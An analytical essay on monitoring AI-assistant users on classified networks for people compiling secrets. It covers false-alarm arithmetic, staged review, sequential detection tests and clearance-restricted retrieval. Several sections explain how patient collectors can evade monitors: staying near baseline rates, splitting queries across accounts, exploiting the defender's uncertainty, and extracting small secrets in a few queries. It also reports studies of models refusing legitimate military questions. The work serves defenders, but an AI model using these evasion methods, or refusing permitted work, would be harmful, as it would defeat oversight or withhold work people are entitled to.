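The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 per account. That volume should trigger a simple per-account limit. Alibaba's system added a fixed prompt to every request. Khilar treats this prompt as the link between the accounts, but Anthropic describes it only as a way of extracting Claude's reasoning.

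According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or about six per account per day. The requests came from real people, and Khilar suspects that a monitor that sees only the queries might be unable to tell such accounts from ordinary ones, though the study did not simulate this. Anthropic still found the network, presumably with the help of metadata.

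This record warrants caution because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has published neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for its linking methods. Its reports also can't include campaigns it failed to link. A joint advisory from the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI gives the record some support, although it draws partly on AI companies' own disclosures. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory describes groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and recommends comparing timing and behavior across them.

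Copying campaigns are also unusually easy to detect. The 24,000 accounts in the February report averaged more than 600 exchanges each, while reconstructing the sailing date takes four questions in total. People who run thousands of accounts leave behind shared payment details and synchronized traffic, but a few people seeking one fact may leave neither.

### Colleagues on a closed network

A government network has no payment cards to compare, but its personnel records could show which users share an office, a manager or a project. Google's insider-threat detector uses similar information about colleagues. A monitor could use these records to merge ledgers only for people with a known connection.

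Merging ledgers by team would leave far fewer groups to check. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four people from 1,000 users, but if those users work in 100 teams of ten, the monitor needs only 100 merged ledgers. For a team in the payroll office, a merged ledger of 1111 would be unusual enough to justify checking the log.

The port office's merged ledger would read 1111 in any normal week, because its staff need all four facts to do their jobs. An agency would have to exempt such teams or compare their queries with their own past queries, and either choice would make a collector in the port office harder to detect. Personnel records also omit friendships and marriages, and a wrong grouping can put an innocent colleague under suspicion. A tip from someone who knows the people involved may be more useful than anything in the query log when they cooperate outside their official teams.

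## False alarms and what they cost

Suppose an agency monitors 1,000,000 users for a year, and ten of them try to reconstruct classified information. Its monitor detects 95% of real attempts and flags 1% of innocent users over the year. On average, it flags 9.5 of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. About one flagged user in a thousand is a real case, a precision of just under 0.1%.

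### Precision from three rates

Let *D* be the detection rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate. Real attempts that the monitor flags make up a share *bD* of all users, and innocent people it flags make up a share (1 − *b*)*F*. So

precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

Odds make the effect of a flag easier to see. Among flagged users, the odds of a real attempt are

*b*/(1 − *b*) × *D*/*F*

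Before any flag, the odds that a given user is making a real attempt are 1 to 99,999. A flag is strong evidence because it multiplies those odds by 95%/1%, or 95, but this raises them only to about 1 to 1,053, so the flag is still almost certainly wrong.

If the monitor flagged only 0.01% of innocent users, it would flag about 100 of them, and its precision would rise to almost 9%. Detecting every real case would help far less, raising the original monitor's precision only from 0.095% to 0.1%. For half of the flagged cases to be real, the monitor could flag at most about one innocent user in 105,000.

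This comparison is generous because it holds detection at 95% while false alarms fall a hundredfold. An agency that only raises its monitor's alert threshold will also miss more real cases. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. At one threshold, the test catches eight spies but also fails 1,598 loyal employees. Raising the threshold cuts that number to 39, but the test then catches only two spies. The example assumes a more accurate test than the polygraph is likely to be.

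Ten attempts per million users is also an assumption, but it matches the rate implied by the National Research Council's count of one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. That count omits spies who were never caught, and the council thought that telling secrets to unauthorized people was probably far more common than espionage.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people counted as innocent had worked out a secret from idle curiosity, like the clerk who likes ships. Counting them as real attempts would raise precision to about 10%.

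### Axelsson's argument and the detectors since

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this arithmetic to computer intrusions. Its example is a small installation with a couple of dozen users that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, or 100,000 events of ten records each, including two intrusions. Even if a detector catches both, it can flag only about one innocent event in 100,000, or one a day, if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of all alarms would be real.

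Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. Every anomaly detector he examined had a false-alarm rate at least ten times too high, but some programs that looked for known attacks came close to meeting the requirement.

The arithmetic follows from Bayes' theorem, and *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still lists it among the structural weaknesses of intrusion detection. Engineers have had success changing what a detector judges. Axelsson acknowledged that someone using a stolen account would probably leave traces in many more records than his scenario assumed. Google's Facade exploits this by ranking people on a week of activity, which gives it more evidence for each decision.

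Detectors built on language models still raise many false alarms. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o both found all four threats in a test, but with false-alarm rates of 10% and 44.5%. Their F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alerts that are real threats) and detection, imply precision of roughly 9% and 2%. *HIDBench* (2026) tested newer models on records of attacks on computers. On a harder collection of attacks, their average precision fell from 84% to 24% in one set of records and from 78% to 7% in another. At least part of that drop came from overlapping attacks that were hard to separate, so it doesn't measure the effect of the base rate alone.

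F1 can also hide the problem. In *OrgForge-IT*, two models had the same F1 of 0.80 for their final verdicts, but one escalated three people for review and the other escalated 41. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that researchers should analyze false positives as closely as successful detections. An agency choosing between those two models would learn more from that analysis than from their F1 scores.

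### The same monitor in three units

At 100 false alarms a day, Axelsson's detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of events. But the installation has just a couple of dozen users, so this amounts to about four false alarms per user per day.

The same thing can happen with an AI assistant. Suppose each of 1,000,000 innocent users asks 20 questions a week for 50 weeks, and the monitor wrongly flags one question in 10,000. If its errors are independent, these three rates all describe it:

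| Unit | False-alarm rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per query | 0.01% | 2,000 false alarms a week |
| Per user per week | 0.2% | About 2,000 people flagged in a week |
| Per user per year | 9.5% | About 95,000 people flagged in a year |

The monitor classifies 99.99% of innocent questions correctly, yet it would still put almost one employee in ten under suspicion every year if its errors fell at random. In practice the errors would cluster, because people whose jobs lead them to ask odd questions will keep asking them. Fewer than 95,000 people would then share the year's 100,000 false alarms, and some of them would be flagged repeatedly.

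The 9% precision in the earlier example therefore depends on 0.01% being a rate per user per year. If it were a weekly rate, the monitor would flag about 5,000 innocent people over the year. Precision would then be about 0.2% if the monitor still caught 9.5 real attempts. A longer period also gives the monitor more chances to catch a real attempt, so a publisher should give the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for the same unit and period.

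### The planner's alert

A monitor designed to detect compilation will raise false alarms about the best intelligence analysts first. Their job is to combine scattered facts into a conclusion that no single fact contains, and they do it quickly and across many subjects.

Security staff who monitor company networks face a similar problem. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners at seven security operations centers. The practitioners attributed most of their false positives to "benign triggers", alarms that correctly detect something but have a legitimate explanation in ordinary work. The nuclear classifier's mistaken flags over news events and those of Khilar's monitor over honest test teams were of this kind.

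An alert about the planner who arranges the ship's escort is also a false alarm. Her ledger reads 1111 because she has received all four facts about the sailing date, so software that interpreted her questions more accurately would only flag her with more confidence.

For people in her job, the alert is also very weak evidence. Suppose 95% of collectors in planning posts fill the ledger in a given month, and so do 90% of honest planners. An alert about a planner then multiplies the odds of a real attempt by only 1.06. If collectors in supply posts also fill it 95% of the time, but only one honest supply clerk in 1,000 does, an alert about a supply clerk multiplies the odds by 950.

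A reviewer checking on the planner might start with a code number, four port documents and 50 questions in a week, up from eight in a typical week. The personnel system still lists her old post. He asks for the text of her questions, which he can read only if he is authorized to know the sailing date, because the answers reveal it. He could clear everything up in five minutes by calling her supervisor, but the supervisor would then know that security is interested in her. So he looks for the order that assigned her to the escort, finds that her questions began the day after it, and closes the case.

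He has established that she had a reason to ask, but not that she keeps the date to herself, since a spy in her job would leave the same log and the same order. The National Research Council found a similar confusion in federal agencies, where many officials believed that passing a polygraph "cleared" a person of suspicion.

The planner will set off the alert again when the next ship prepares to sail. The agency could suppress alerts about this port until her assignment ends. That would spare her and the reviewer repeated false alarms, but it would also let a collector in her post query about the port without triggering an alert. The exemption should therefore cover only the data she needs and expire automatically.

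### Who pays for a false alarm

False alarms affect reviewers first, by taking up their time. If a full review takes eight hours, reviewing 10,000 false alarms takes 80,000 hours, or a year's work for 40 people, while reviewing 100 takes 800 hours.

The closest public evidence on government staff whose searches are audited concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows agencies to collect foreigners' communications. The FBI can then search these for information about Americans. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes a system that checks compliance with written rules and doesn't look for anomalies. An FBI audit unit of six people, with more than a dozen vacancies, was reviewing all of the roughly 5,500 searches about Americans that staff ran each year. Several witnesses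 doubted that the unit could keep this up alongside its other duties, particularly if the number of searches rose. By comparison, users of GenAI.mil typed tens of millions of prompts in five months.

Overloaded reviewers may stop believing the alarms. In 2013, a new detection tool at the US retailer Target detected the malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff ignored it. In their survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that security staff didn't consider false positives a significant problem. The findings may differ partly because people define false positives differently, since someone who expects harmless activity to trigger alarms may not count those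 alarms as errors.

An adversary can exploit this fatigue. Axelsson cites old security lore that a burglar should tamper with an alarm during business hours, when guards are used to it going off by mistake.

If the monitor blocks answers, false alarms keep users from getting work done. There are no public figures on how often this happens in government, but *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models themselves refuse legitimate military questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model was likely to refuse, and 31 public models outright refused between 26% and 98% of them. GPT 5.2 refused 95%, Gemini 3 Flash 55% and Grok 4 45%, though the versions on GenAI.mil may behave differently. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and so benefits from such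 results, but one of its own models refused 97%.

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the veterans chose the questions to provoke refusals. DeepSeek R1 refused 26% of them but only 1.3% of the questions on military doctrine in *ARMOR 2025* (2026). Even there, refusals tended to concentrate on high-consequence subjects, such as when troops may open fire. Government customers seem to have complained about refusals, since Anthropic says in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that it built these models on their feedback and that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

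The worst harm to a flagged person may be a suspicion that nobody resolves. The National Research Council cites a commission on FBI security, which reported that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers involved were in practice suspended, some for years, which devastated morale. Such cases also make the agency lose trained people and may deter others from applying.

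Finally, people may stop searching. The FBI ran 57,094 searches about Americans in the year to November 2023 and 5,518 the following year. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General about "audit fatigue" and colleagues who feared "FISA jail", their name for the penalties for an improper search. Some worried that the FBI could miss serious threats as a result.

This is evidence, but not proof, that monitoring frightened people off. None of the witnesses who ran searches admitted being reluctant themselves, and nobody had analyzed the causes. An April 2024 law also required approval before each such search. An even larger fall, from almost 3 million in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022, came after the FBI changed its systems to leave this data out of searches by default. Some of the searches that stopped were presumably improper or useless. The Record reports that only 28% of searches returned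 anything in 2025, so an employee might reasonably decide many weren't worth the paperwork.

The intelligence community's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that the total recovered slightly to 7,413 in 2025 and that 98.9% of reviewed searches followed the rules. Anyone involved in a search that breaks the rules immediately loses access to the raw data until a review is complete. An anomaly monitor could discourage people more than this system does, because employees can't learn in advance what will look unusual, as they can with written rules.

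### When the odds justify acting

An agency that acts on a flag risks harming an innocent person, and one that doesn't act risks a leak. Let *p* be the probability that the flagged person is guilty. If acting prevents the leak, it is worthwhile when *p* × (cost of a miss) exceeds (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). Rearranged, the rule is to act when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

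The left side is the odds of guilt. The table applies the rule to a leak that would cost $10 million, using invented costs for three possible actions.

| Action | Cost if the person is innocent | Odds needed | Monitor with 1% false alarms (odds 1 to 1,053) | Monitor with 0.01% (odds 1 to 10.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | $1,000 | 1 to 10,000 | Justified | Justified |
| Suspension | $100,000 | 1 to 100 | Not justified | Justified |
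| Dismissal | $2 million | 1 to 5 | Not justified | Not justified |

So there is no single threshold for acting, and the same flag can justify reading someone's log but not taking away their access. The rule also compares each action only with doing nothing. With the better monitor, it would justify suspending everyone flagged, about ten innocent people for each guilty one, even though an eight-hour review first would spare most of the innocent. Before acting, an agency should ask whether a less disruptive step could improve the odds that a flagged person is guilty.

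If a leak would be catastrophic, the rule seems to justify almost any number of false alarms. This argument is hard to dismiss for weapon designs or the names of secret agents, where one miss could lead to many deaths. But it would also justify reviewing everyone, which its supporters may not want. If the cost of a leak rises to $100 million, a full review needs odds of only 1 to 100,000, which every user meets before any flag. The agency would have to review all 1,000,000 people, which would take 4,000 full-time reviewers. Each reviewer could also read the secrets other people had compiled.

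Long before that, the agency runs out of reviewers. Suppose it has five, who can complete 1,250 full reviews a year. The monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10,000 cases, so reviewers who pick at random will reach only one or two of the 9.5 real ones. If a stricter threshold cuts the detection rate to 50% but flags only 1,000 innocent people, the reviewers can examine every case, including about five real ones. With the same staff, the stricter threshold catches about four times as many people.

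If the monitor can rank its alerts, reviewers should start at the top, and the useful measure is how many real attempts appear among the first 1,250. The risk of catastrophe is then a good reason to hire more reviewers, but lowering the threshold would achieve nothing if the same five people review the alerts. Anyone who makes this argument also has to count the disasters that monitoring could cause, such as an attack that an analyst fails to foresee because she was afraid to ask about it.

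The National Research Council advised against basing polygraph screening decisions on a single cost-benefit calculation because it considered the estimates too weak and saw no scientific way to weigh morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. Those objections are fair, and the dollar figures here shouldn't set anyone's policy, but the rule still shows what a policy implies. An agency that suspends people at odds of 1 to 1,053 is treating one leak as worse than 1,053 wrongful suspensions, and its leaders should be willing to defend that judgment.

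### Reviewing in stages

Staged review applies quick checks to everyone flagged and longer ones only to those who remain. Suppose a clerk in the security office spends ten minutes comparing each alert with the person's current assignment, and an investigator then gives each remaining case an eight-hour review. Suppose also that each check keeps 90% of the real attempts it receives and 2% of the innocent people.

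| After | Real attempts left | Innocent people left | Precision | Hours spent on the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated monitor | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% | – |
| Assignment check | 8.6 | 200 | 4% | 1,670 |
| Full review | 7.7 | 4 | 66% | 1,670 |

The work now takes fewer than two full-time people instead of 40, and about two thirds of the final cases are real. But detection has fallen from 95% to 77%, because each stage can wrongly dismiss a real collector.

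These gains depend on each stage using new evidence. If the second reader only judges again whether the questions look odd, the planner will fail twice for the same reason. Medical screening works because doctors can follow a cheap test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council pointed out that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph, and found no serious studies of multi-step screening for spies. Query monitoring has a somewhat better chance of working this way, since assignments, travel records and finances can add evidence the log lacks.

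Simulations show a similar trade-off. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, raising a conventional system's alert threshold increased precision from 35% to 46%, but reduced detection from 91% to 75% and tripled the average time to detection. Adding richer forensic evidence to a staged design eliminated the confirmed false positives, but also delayed confirmation. Such delays matter for time-sensitive information such as a ship's sailing date, because the ship may leave before an alert is confirmed.

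Requiring more matching attributes also has diminishing returns. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models innocent people who match a suspicious profile by chance. If they match one attribute on average, about 8% will match at least three, 0.4% at least five and 0.008% at least seven. False flags therefore fall quickly as the requirement rises, but once it exceeds the number of attributes a typical target shows, the system starts to miss real targets.

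The order of the stages should also protect the person under review. An agency can wait to contact the supervisor until the full review turns up a reason to do so. The National Research Council recommended that a failed polygraph should at most trigger a detailed investigation and never justify a personnel decision by itself. The same rule makes sense for an anomaly score.

The agency must also decide what to do with alerts it has closed. In the example, the assignment check dismisses about 9,800 innocent people and one real collector. Each dismissed person is still about ten times as likely as the average user to be a collector, so a closed alert could be useful if other evidence turns up later. But if closed alerts go into personnel files, thousands of innocent people may have to explain them when their clearances come up for renewal. It would be fairer to keep them out of those files and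 delete them after a fixed period.

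## How patience limits detection

Because false alarms do so much damage, an agency has to wait for strong evidence before it acts against anyone, and a patient adversary produces that evidence slowly. In statistical terms, a patient adversary's behavior differs less from ordinary behavior, but for longer. A formula from the 1940s gives the length of time the monitor must then watch.

### The waiting time

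Suppose a sensitive subject accounts for 1.48% of ordinary users' queries and 3% of a collector's. The 1.48% comes from Khilar, who measured how often ordinary ChatGPT users asked about the kind of math sought by simulated users who were trying to copy a model. Nobody appears to have published such a figure for a classified system.

Relative entropy measures how easily data can distinguish two patterns. For an ordinary share *p* and a collector's share *c*, it is

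*d* = *c* ln(*c*/*p*) + (1 − *c*) ln((1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*))

per query. If the shares are equal, *d* is zero and no amount of data will help.

The monitor uses this difference to keep a running score for each user. With *p* at 1.48% and *c* at 3%, each query about the sensitive subject adds ln(*c*/*p*), or 0.71, and any other query subtracts about 0.016. A hundred queries from the collector raise the score by about 0.6 on average, while a hundred from an ordinary user lower it by about 0.5. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(100), or 4.6.

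This threshold gives an innocent user at most a 1% chance of setting off the alarm, even if monitoring never ends. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the user's queries are if the user is a collector than if the user is innocent. For an innocent user, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. The gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100.

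The average wait is about ln(100)/*d* queries:

| Collector's share | *d* | Queries needed | Weeks at 100 a week | Sensitive queries by then | Of these, beyond the ordinary share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 42 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.026 | 175 | 1.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 3% | 0.0061 | 750 | 7.5 | 23 | 11 |
| 2% | 0.00084 | 5,500 | 55 | 110 | 29 |

A collector who goes from 3% to 2% asks about two thirds fewer extra questions each week but has seven times as many weeks before the alarm, and so gets more than twice as many extra answers in total.

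A better algorithm can't shorten these waits by much. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any test that eventually catches every collector under the same limit on false alarms needs at least ln(100)/*d* queries on average.

A hundred queries a week is also far more than the one to three that the average GenAI.mil user typed. At three a week, the test would take almost five years to detect the user at 3% and about 35 years to detect the user at 2%.

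A 1% false-alarm rate may also be too high. In the earlier example of ten real attempts among a million users, 50% precision required a rate of about one in 105,000. The natural logarithm of 105,000 is 11.6, so the waits become 2.5 times as long, or about 19 weeks and 138 weeks at 100 queries a week. That is a fairly modest increase for a thousandfold reduction in false alarms, but the second wait is now more than two and a half years.

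These figures rest on several assumptions that favor the defender, including that the monitor sorts every query correctly, is given the collector's share in advance and starts counting when the collecting starts. If the share is unknown, Agrawal and colleagues show that the wait grows somewhat faster than 1/*d* as the two patterns get closer. The calculation also treats queries as independent and gives every innocent user the same 1.48%, but people ask in bursts, and port schedulers ask about ports all day. On the other hand, a monitor that also considered the documents fetched or the time of day could gather more evidence from each query.

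### When the collecting starts later

An employee may work honestly for ten years before starting to collect information. By then the simple running score would be far below zero, and it would have to climb back before the collecting could trigger an alarm. A standard remedy called CuSum never lets the score drop below zero. But a score that keeps restarting from zero will eventually trigger an alarm about anyone, so the agency has to limit how often false alarms occur. If it accepts an average of one per innocent user per century, it will flag about 1% of innocent users a year.

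*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) calculates how long CuSum takes to detect someone who knows this limit and adapts to it. By its formulas, detecting the users at 3% and 2% takes roughly 11 and 60 weeks at 100 queries a week, only a little longer than before.

The delay is much longer for smaller differences. Let γ be the average number of queries between false alarms. For a fixed change in behavior, the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. But once *d* falls to about 1/γ, the delay is of the same order as γ, so the alarm for a real collector comes about as late as a false one. With one false alarm a century, γ is 520,000 queries. A user who asks little more than one extra sensitive question a year reaches that point, and the formulas give an average delay of about 46 years.

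### The square-root law

The waiting time also limits how much a collector can take. Over *n* queries, according to Khilar, someone who stays below the threshold of the best possible test can add only about

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) *n* ln(1/α))

useful queries to the *pn* that ordinary users would send anyway, where α is the false-alarm rate. Khilar's simulated copying campaign sent 1,640 queries a week, or 19,680 over twelve weeks. At *p* = 1.48%, ordinary users would put about 291 of these to the useful subject, and the law allows about 51 more.

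Watching for four times as long only doubles this allowance, so a collector must keep slowing down to stay hidden longer. The law holds because the number of extra questions asked at a steady rate grows in proportion to *n*, while chance variation in innocent behavior grows only with √*n*.

The same law applies to secret radio communication. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) explains that the amount of data a sender can hide from an eavesdropper grows with the square root of the number of transmissions. If the sender doesn't know the minimum noise level in the eavesdropper's reception, that amount must grow even more slowly. By analogy, an agency should keep its baselines and thresholds confidential, because a collector who doesn't know them has to be more cautious.

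Uncertainty on the defender's side has the opposite effect. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) notes that a sender can beat the square-root law when the eavesdropper is unsure what the channel looks like without a hidden message. Suppose innocent users devote 1% to 2% of their queries to a subject, and the monitor can't tell in advance which share is normal for a given user. A steady 2% then never becomes strong evidence, and the extra answers accumulate in proportion to time. Accurate peer groups narrow that range, which seems a better use of effort than a more elaborate test.

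Counting people instead of queries has a similar limit. Khilar calculates that if 0.25% of innocent accounts normally work on a subject, a monitor watching 100,000 accounts for twelve weeks could miss an increase of about 14 accounts. A single collector who transfers to the port office would add only one.

### Innocent users who behave the same way

Some collectors behave exactly like innocent users. Khilar proves that if a group of innocent users behaves exactly like the collectors in a share π of weeks, a weekly test with a false-alarm rate of α can detect at most α/π of real campaigns.

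For example, suppose the test is allowed to raise false alarms in at most 1% of innocent weeks, and honest staff preparing a ship for sea produce the same pattern as collectors in 5% of those weeks. The test can then detect at most 1%/5%, or 20%, of collectors. If it caught half of them, it would also flag half of the innocent weeks with that pattern. That alone would produce false alarms in 2.5% of innocent weeks, which is over the limit.

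For a spy in the planner's job, π could be 100%, because honest planners ask the same questions every week. The test would then detect the spy in at most 1% of weeks, no better than a random alarm.

Persistence can reveal a collector when honest staff produce the same pattern only intermittently. If honest staff produce it in 5% of weeks at random, they produce it in two given consecutive weeks only 0.25% of the time. This is below the permitted false-alarm rate, so the bound no longer limits a test that requires the pattern in both weeks. The test helps only against a collector who needs to produce the pattern in two consecutive weeks.

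### How many answers a secret takes

The square-root law helps defenders protect something large. A copier needs thousands of useful answers and must give up most of them to stay hidden. In Khilar's experiments, campaigns that evaded every version of the monitor gave the copier at most 42% of the improvement in math that a detectable campaign gave.

The clerk who likes ships worked out the sailing date from four answers. At 100 queries a week, he would ask about 340 questions between his first question about the port and his last. In that time, an ordinary user who asked about the port in 1.48% of their queries would ask about five port questions, slightly more than the clerk. Even a user who asked about the port in 10% of their queries would, on average, have asked four port questions by the time the alarm went off, as many as the clerk needed.

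The 1.48% baseline may be far too high for most clerks. If clerks like him normally ask about the port in only one query in 1,000, the best test would need about 255 queries to detect him and would raise the alarm at about his third port question. But the test works only if somebody has already decided to count tides, food, tugs and piers as one subject. An agency watching 1,000 such subjects would have to divide its 1% false-alarm allowance among them, and the test would then need about 640 queries, almost twice as many as he asks.

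Other experiments also suggest that small facts can be extracted with few questions. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval systems on Wikipedia articles and scientific papers whose facts were treated as private. One defense removed any passage that copied the source too closely, which eliminated copying of 20 tokens or more. An automated attacker that could read each answer before asking the next question still recovered 48.3% of the private facts from one model in three queries. These were single facts from single documents, so the result is limited evidence about compilation. But a monitor that judges people by how much they ask would have almost no evidence after three queries.

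Statistics on query volume can't protect small secrets. A record of what each user has learned, or a disclosure budget that never resets, is a better defense.

### Keeping the evidence for long enough

For larger secrets, an agency can make patience less useful to an attacker by never resetting the count. But a monitor can't repeat an ordinary test every week indefinitely, because its false alarms add up. With a weekly threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate, about a quarter of Khilar's runs with no campaign raised at least one alarm within 16 weeks.

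Tests that are valid at any stopping time avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, so analysts can check the score daily and stop at any time. The running score with a threshold of ln(100) is one example. Agrawal and colleagues describe a general form, the e-process, for cases where the monitor doesn't know exactly how innocent users behave.

Anytime-valid tests are slower against obvious attacks. In Khilar's experiments, the ordinary weekly test typically caught the undisguised copying campaign in the first week, and the anytime-valid test caught it in the third. The anytime-valid test took longer because, with about 320 past periods for comparison, even the most unusual week could add only about 2.2 to a score that had to reach 4.6. An agency could reasonably run both, using the weekly test to choose whose log to read and the anytime-valid test as stronger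 evidence.

A running score also protects privacy better than a complete log, because the agency could delete the text of old prompts and keep one number for each user and subject. But an investigator who opened the case a year later couldn't check whether the monitor had sorted the old questions correctly.

A baseline that is continually updated can absorb gradual change. In Khilar's tests, slow growth in copying during the calibration weeks cut the best version's detection rate from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of old baselines alongside the updated one.

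A frozen copy of the baseline can't replace the updated one, because honest behavior changes too. Khilar set thresholds once, on early weeks, with a target of 1% false alarms, but they later flagged 12% of innocent weeks. It seems better to compare queries against both baselines. If someone's queries look normal against the new baseline but strange against last year's, a reviewer can check whether a change of job explains the difference. A spy may already have been at work during the frozen period, so the agency should keep copies from several dates.

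Verified identity matters more for detecting slow collection than fast, since evidence that takes 55 weeks to build up is useless if the person can open a new account after ten. For small differences, *d* is also proportional to the square of the extra share. If one person splits the extra questions evenly among four accounts that the monitor can't link, each account shows a quarter of the extra share. *d* then falls to a sixteenth, so the monitor needs 16 times as many queries from each account. On a government network, an agency can avoid this by attaching the score to the person and carrying it across networks, transfers and replacement accounts. This does little against four colleagues who cooperate, because each is a separate person with a separate score.

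### Secrets that expire

A patient adversary also needs the secret to stay valuable. The sailing date is worth little once the ship has left, and the classification rules allow for this. Under Executive Order 13526, the official who classifies information must set a date or event for its declassification, based on how long it will remain sensitive. For the sailing date, that event could be the ship's departure. If the official can't determine an earlier date, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to as many as 25. The order makes exceptions for the identities of human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, but no information may stay classified indefinitely.

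At 100 queries a week and a 1% false-alarm rate, the square-root law allows one user about 8 extra questions over 30 days, 26 over a year, 84 over ten years and 132 over 25 years. If a secret takes 50 extra answers to assemble, a volume monitor has a good chance of protecting it for a year but not for ten. The sailing date takes only four extra answers, so even a 30-day deadline is too long for the monitor to protect it.

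Agencies can change some secrets regularly so that reconstructed information is useful for less time. If a patrol follows a new timetable every week, last month's answers are useless. Agencies can also release the supporting facts later. If the tug roster and the pier bookings had come out two days before they took effect, the clerk would have had less time to use them, but the people who run the port would have had less time to plan.

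None of this works for information that can't change, such as a weapon's weaknesses or an informant's name. A patient collector has decades to reconstruct such secrets, which are among the most harmful if revealed.

A monitor's list of protected facts should also drop secrets when they expire, or the monitor will keep flagging people for learning things that are no longer secret. That depends on prompt declassification, which often doesn't happen. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that the government's appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August. More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline for its own decision.

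### Retrieval restricted by clearance

Patience doesn't help a user get past an access check, because if the assistant can't fetch a document for that user, it can't do so however many times they ask.

In a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, Liu and colleagues describe a common design that finds the most relevant passages before checking the user's permissions. In one study, this design exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. In another, having the database apply permissions during the search cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. An agency buying an assistant should insist that the database apply permissions during the search.

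Using a language model to decide who may see what calls for caution, even though permissions are complicated and labels are often wrong. An AI filter in the survey reached an F1 score of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter reached 0.93 to 0.94. *Conflux* (2026) gives a more basic reason for caution. An authorized request and an unauthorized one can look identical to the model, and a fixed rule that relies only on the request and the model's own judgment must then treat them the same. No such rule can be guaranteed to block every unauthorized action, so the guarantee has to come from records outside the model, such as the clearance list.

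These checks don't prevent compilation, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also warns. Research has paid little attention to attackers with legitimate access. Only 16 of the 118 papers in the survey treated an authorized user as the attacker, and only 11 let the attacker adapt over several queries.

### Models restricted by clearance

Database permissions can't protect secrets that a model has learned in training. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), an early answer to this problem, divided documents by access level into two sets and trained a model on each. To choose the next word, it combined the two models' probabilities with an average that stays close to the smaller one, such as the harmonic mean. If one model gives a secret word a probability of 90% and the other, which never saw the secret, gives it 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 45% but the harmonic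 mean is only 0.2%. The system averages adjusted probabilities rather than these raw ones, but the effect is the same.

DOMBA assumes that the two sets share no secrets, which is hard to ensure when 20 reports mention the same operation. Segal and colleagues tested it on film reviews and recipes because no access-controlled documents were publicly available. They did not test it for users with several access rights.

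Many later designs add a small set of weights, called an adapter, for each level of access. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a key sent with each request selects a single adapter, while the main model stays unchanged. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separate adapters become burdensome to run and maintain as the number of roles grows, and instead controls permissions inside the model without retraining it. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains the model to take the user's permissions into account before it answers. That could reduce mistakes, but the objection in *Conflux* applies if nothing outside the model enforces the decision.

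*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, probably the most convincing successor so far, which is built into training from the start. The model has a large core and a small module for each restricted subject. Text about a restricted subject always trains that subject's module and only sometimes the core, so switching off the module removes most of what the model learned about the subject. One training run can therefore serve users with different permissions.

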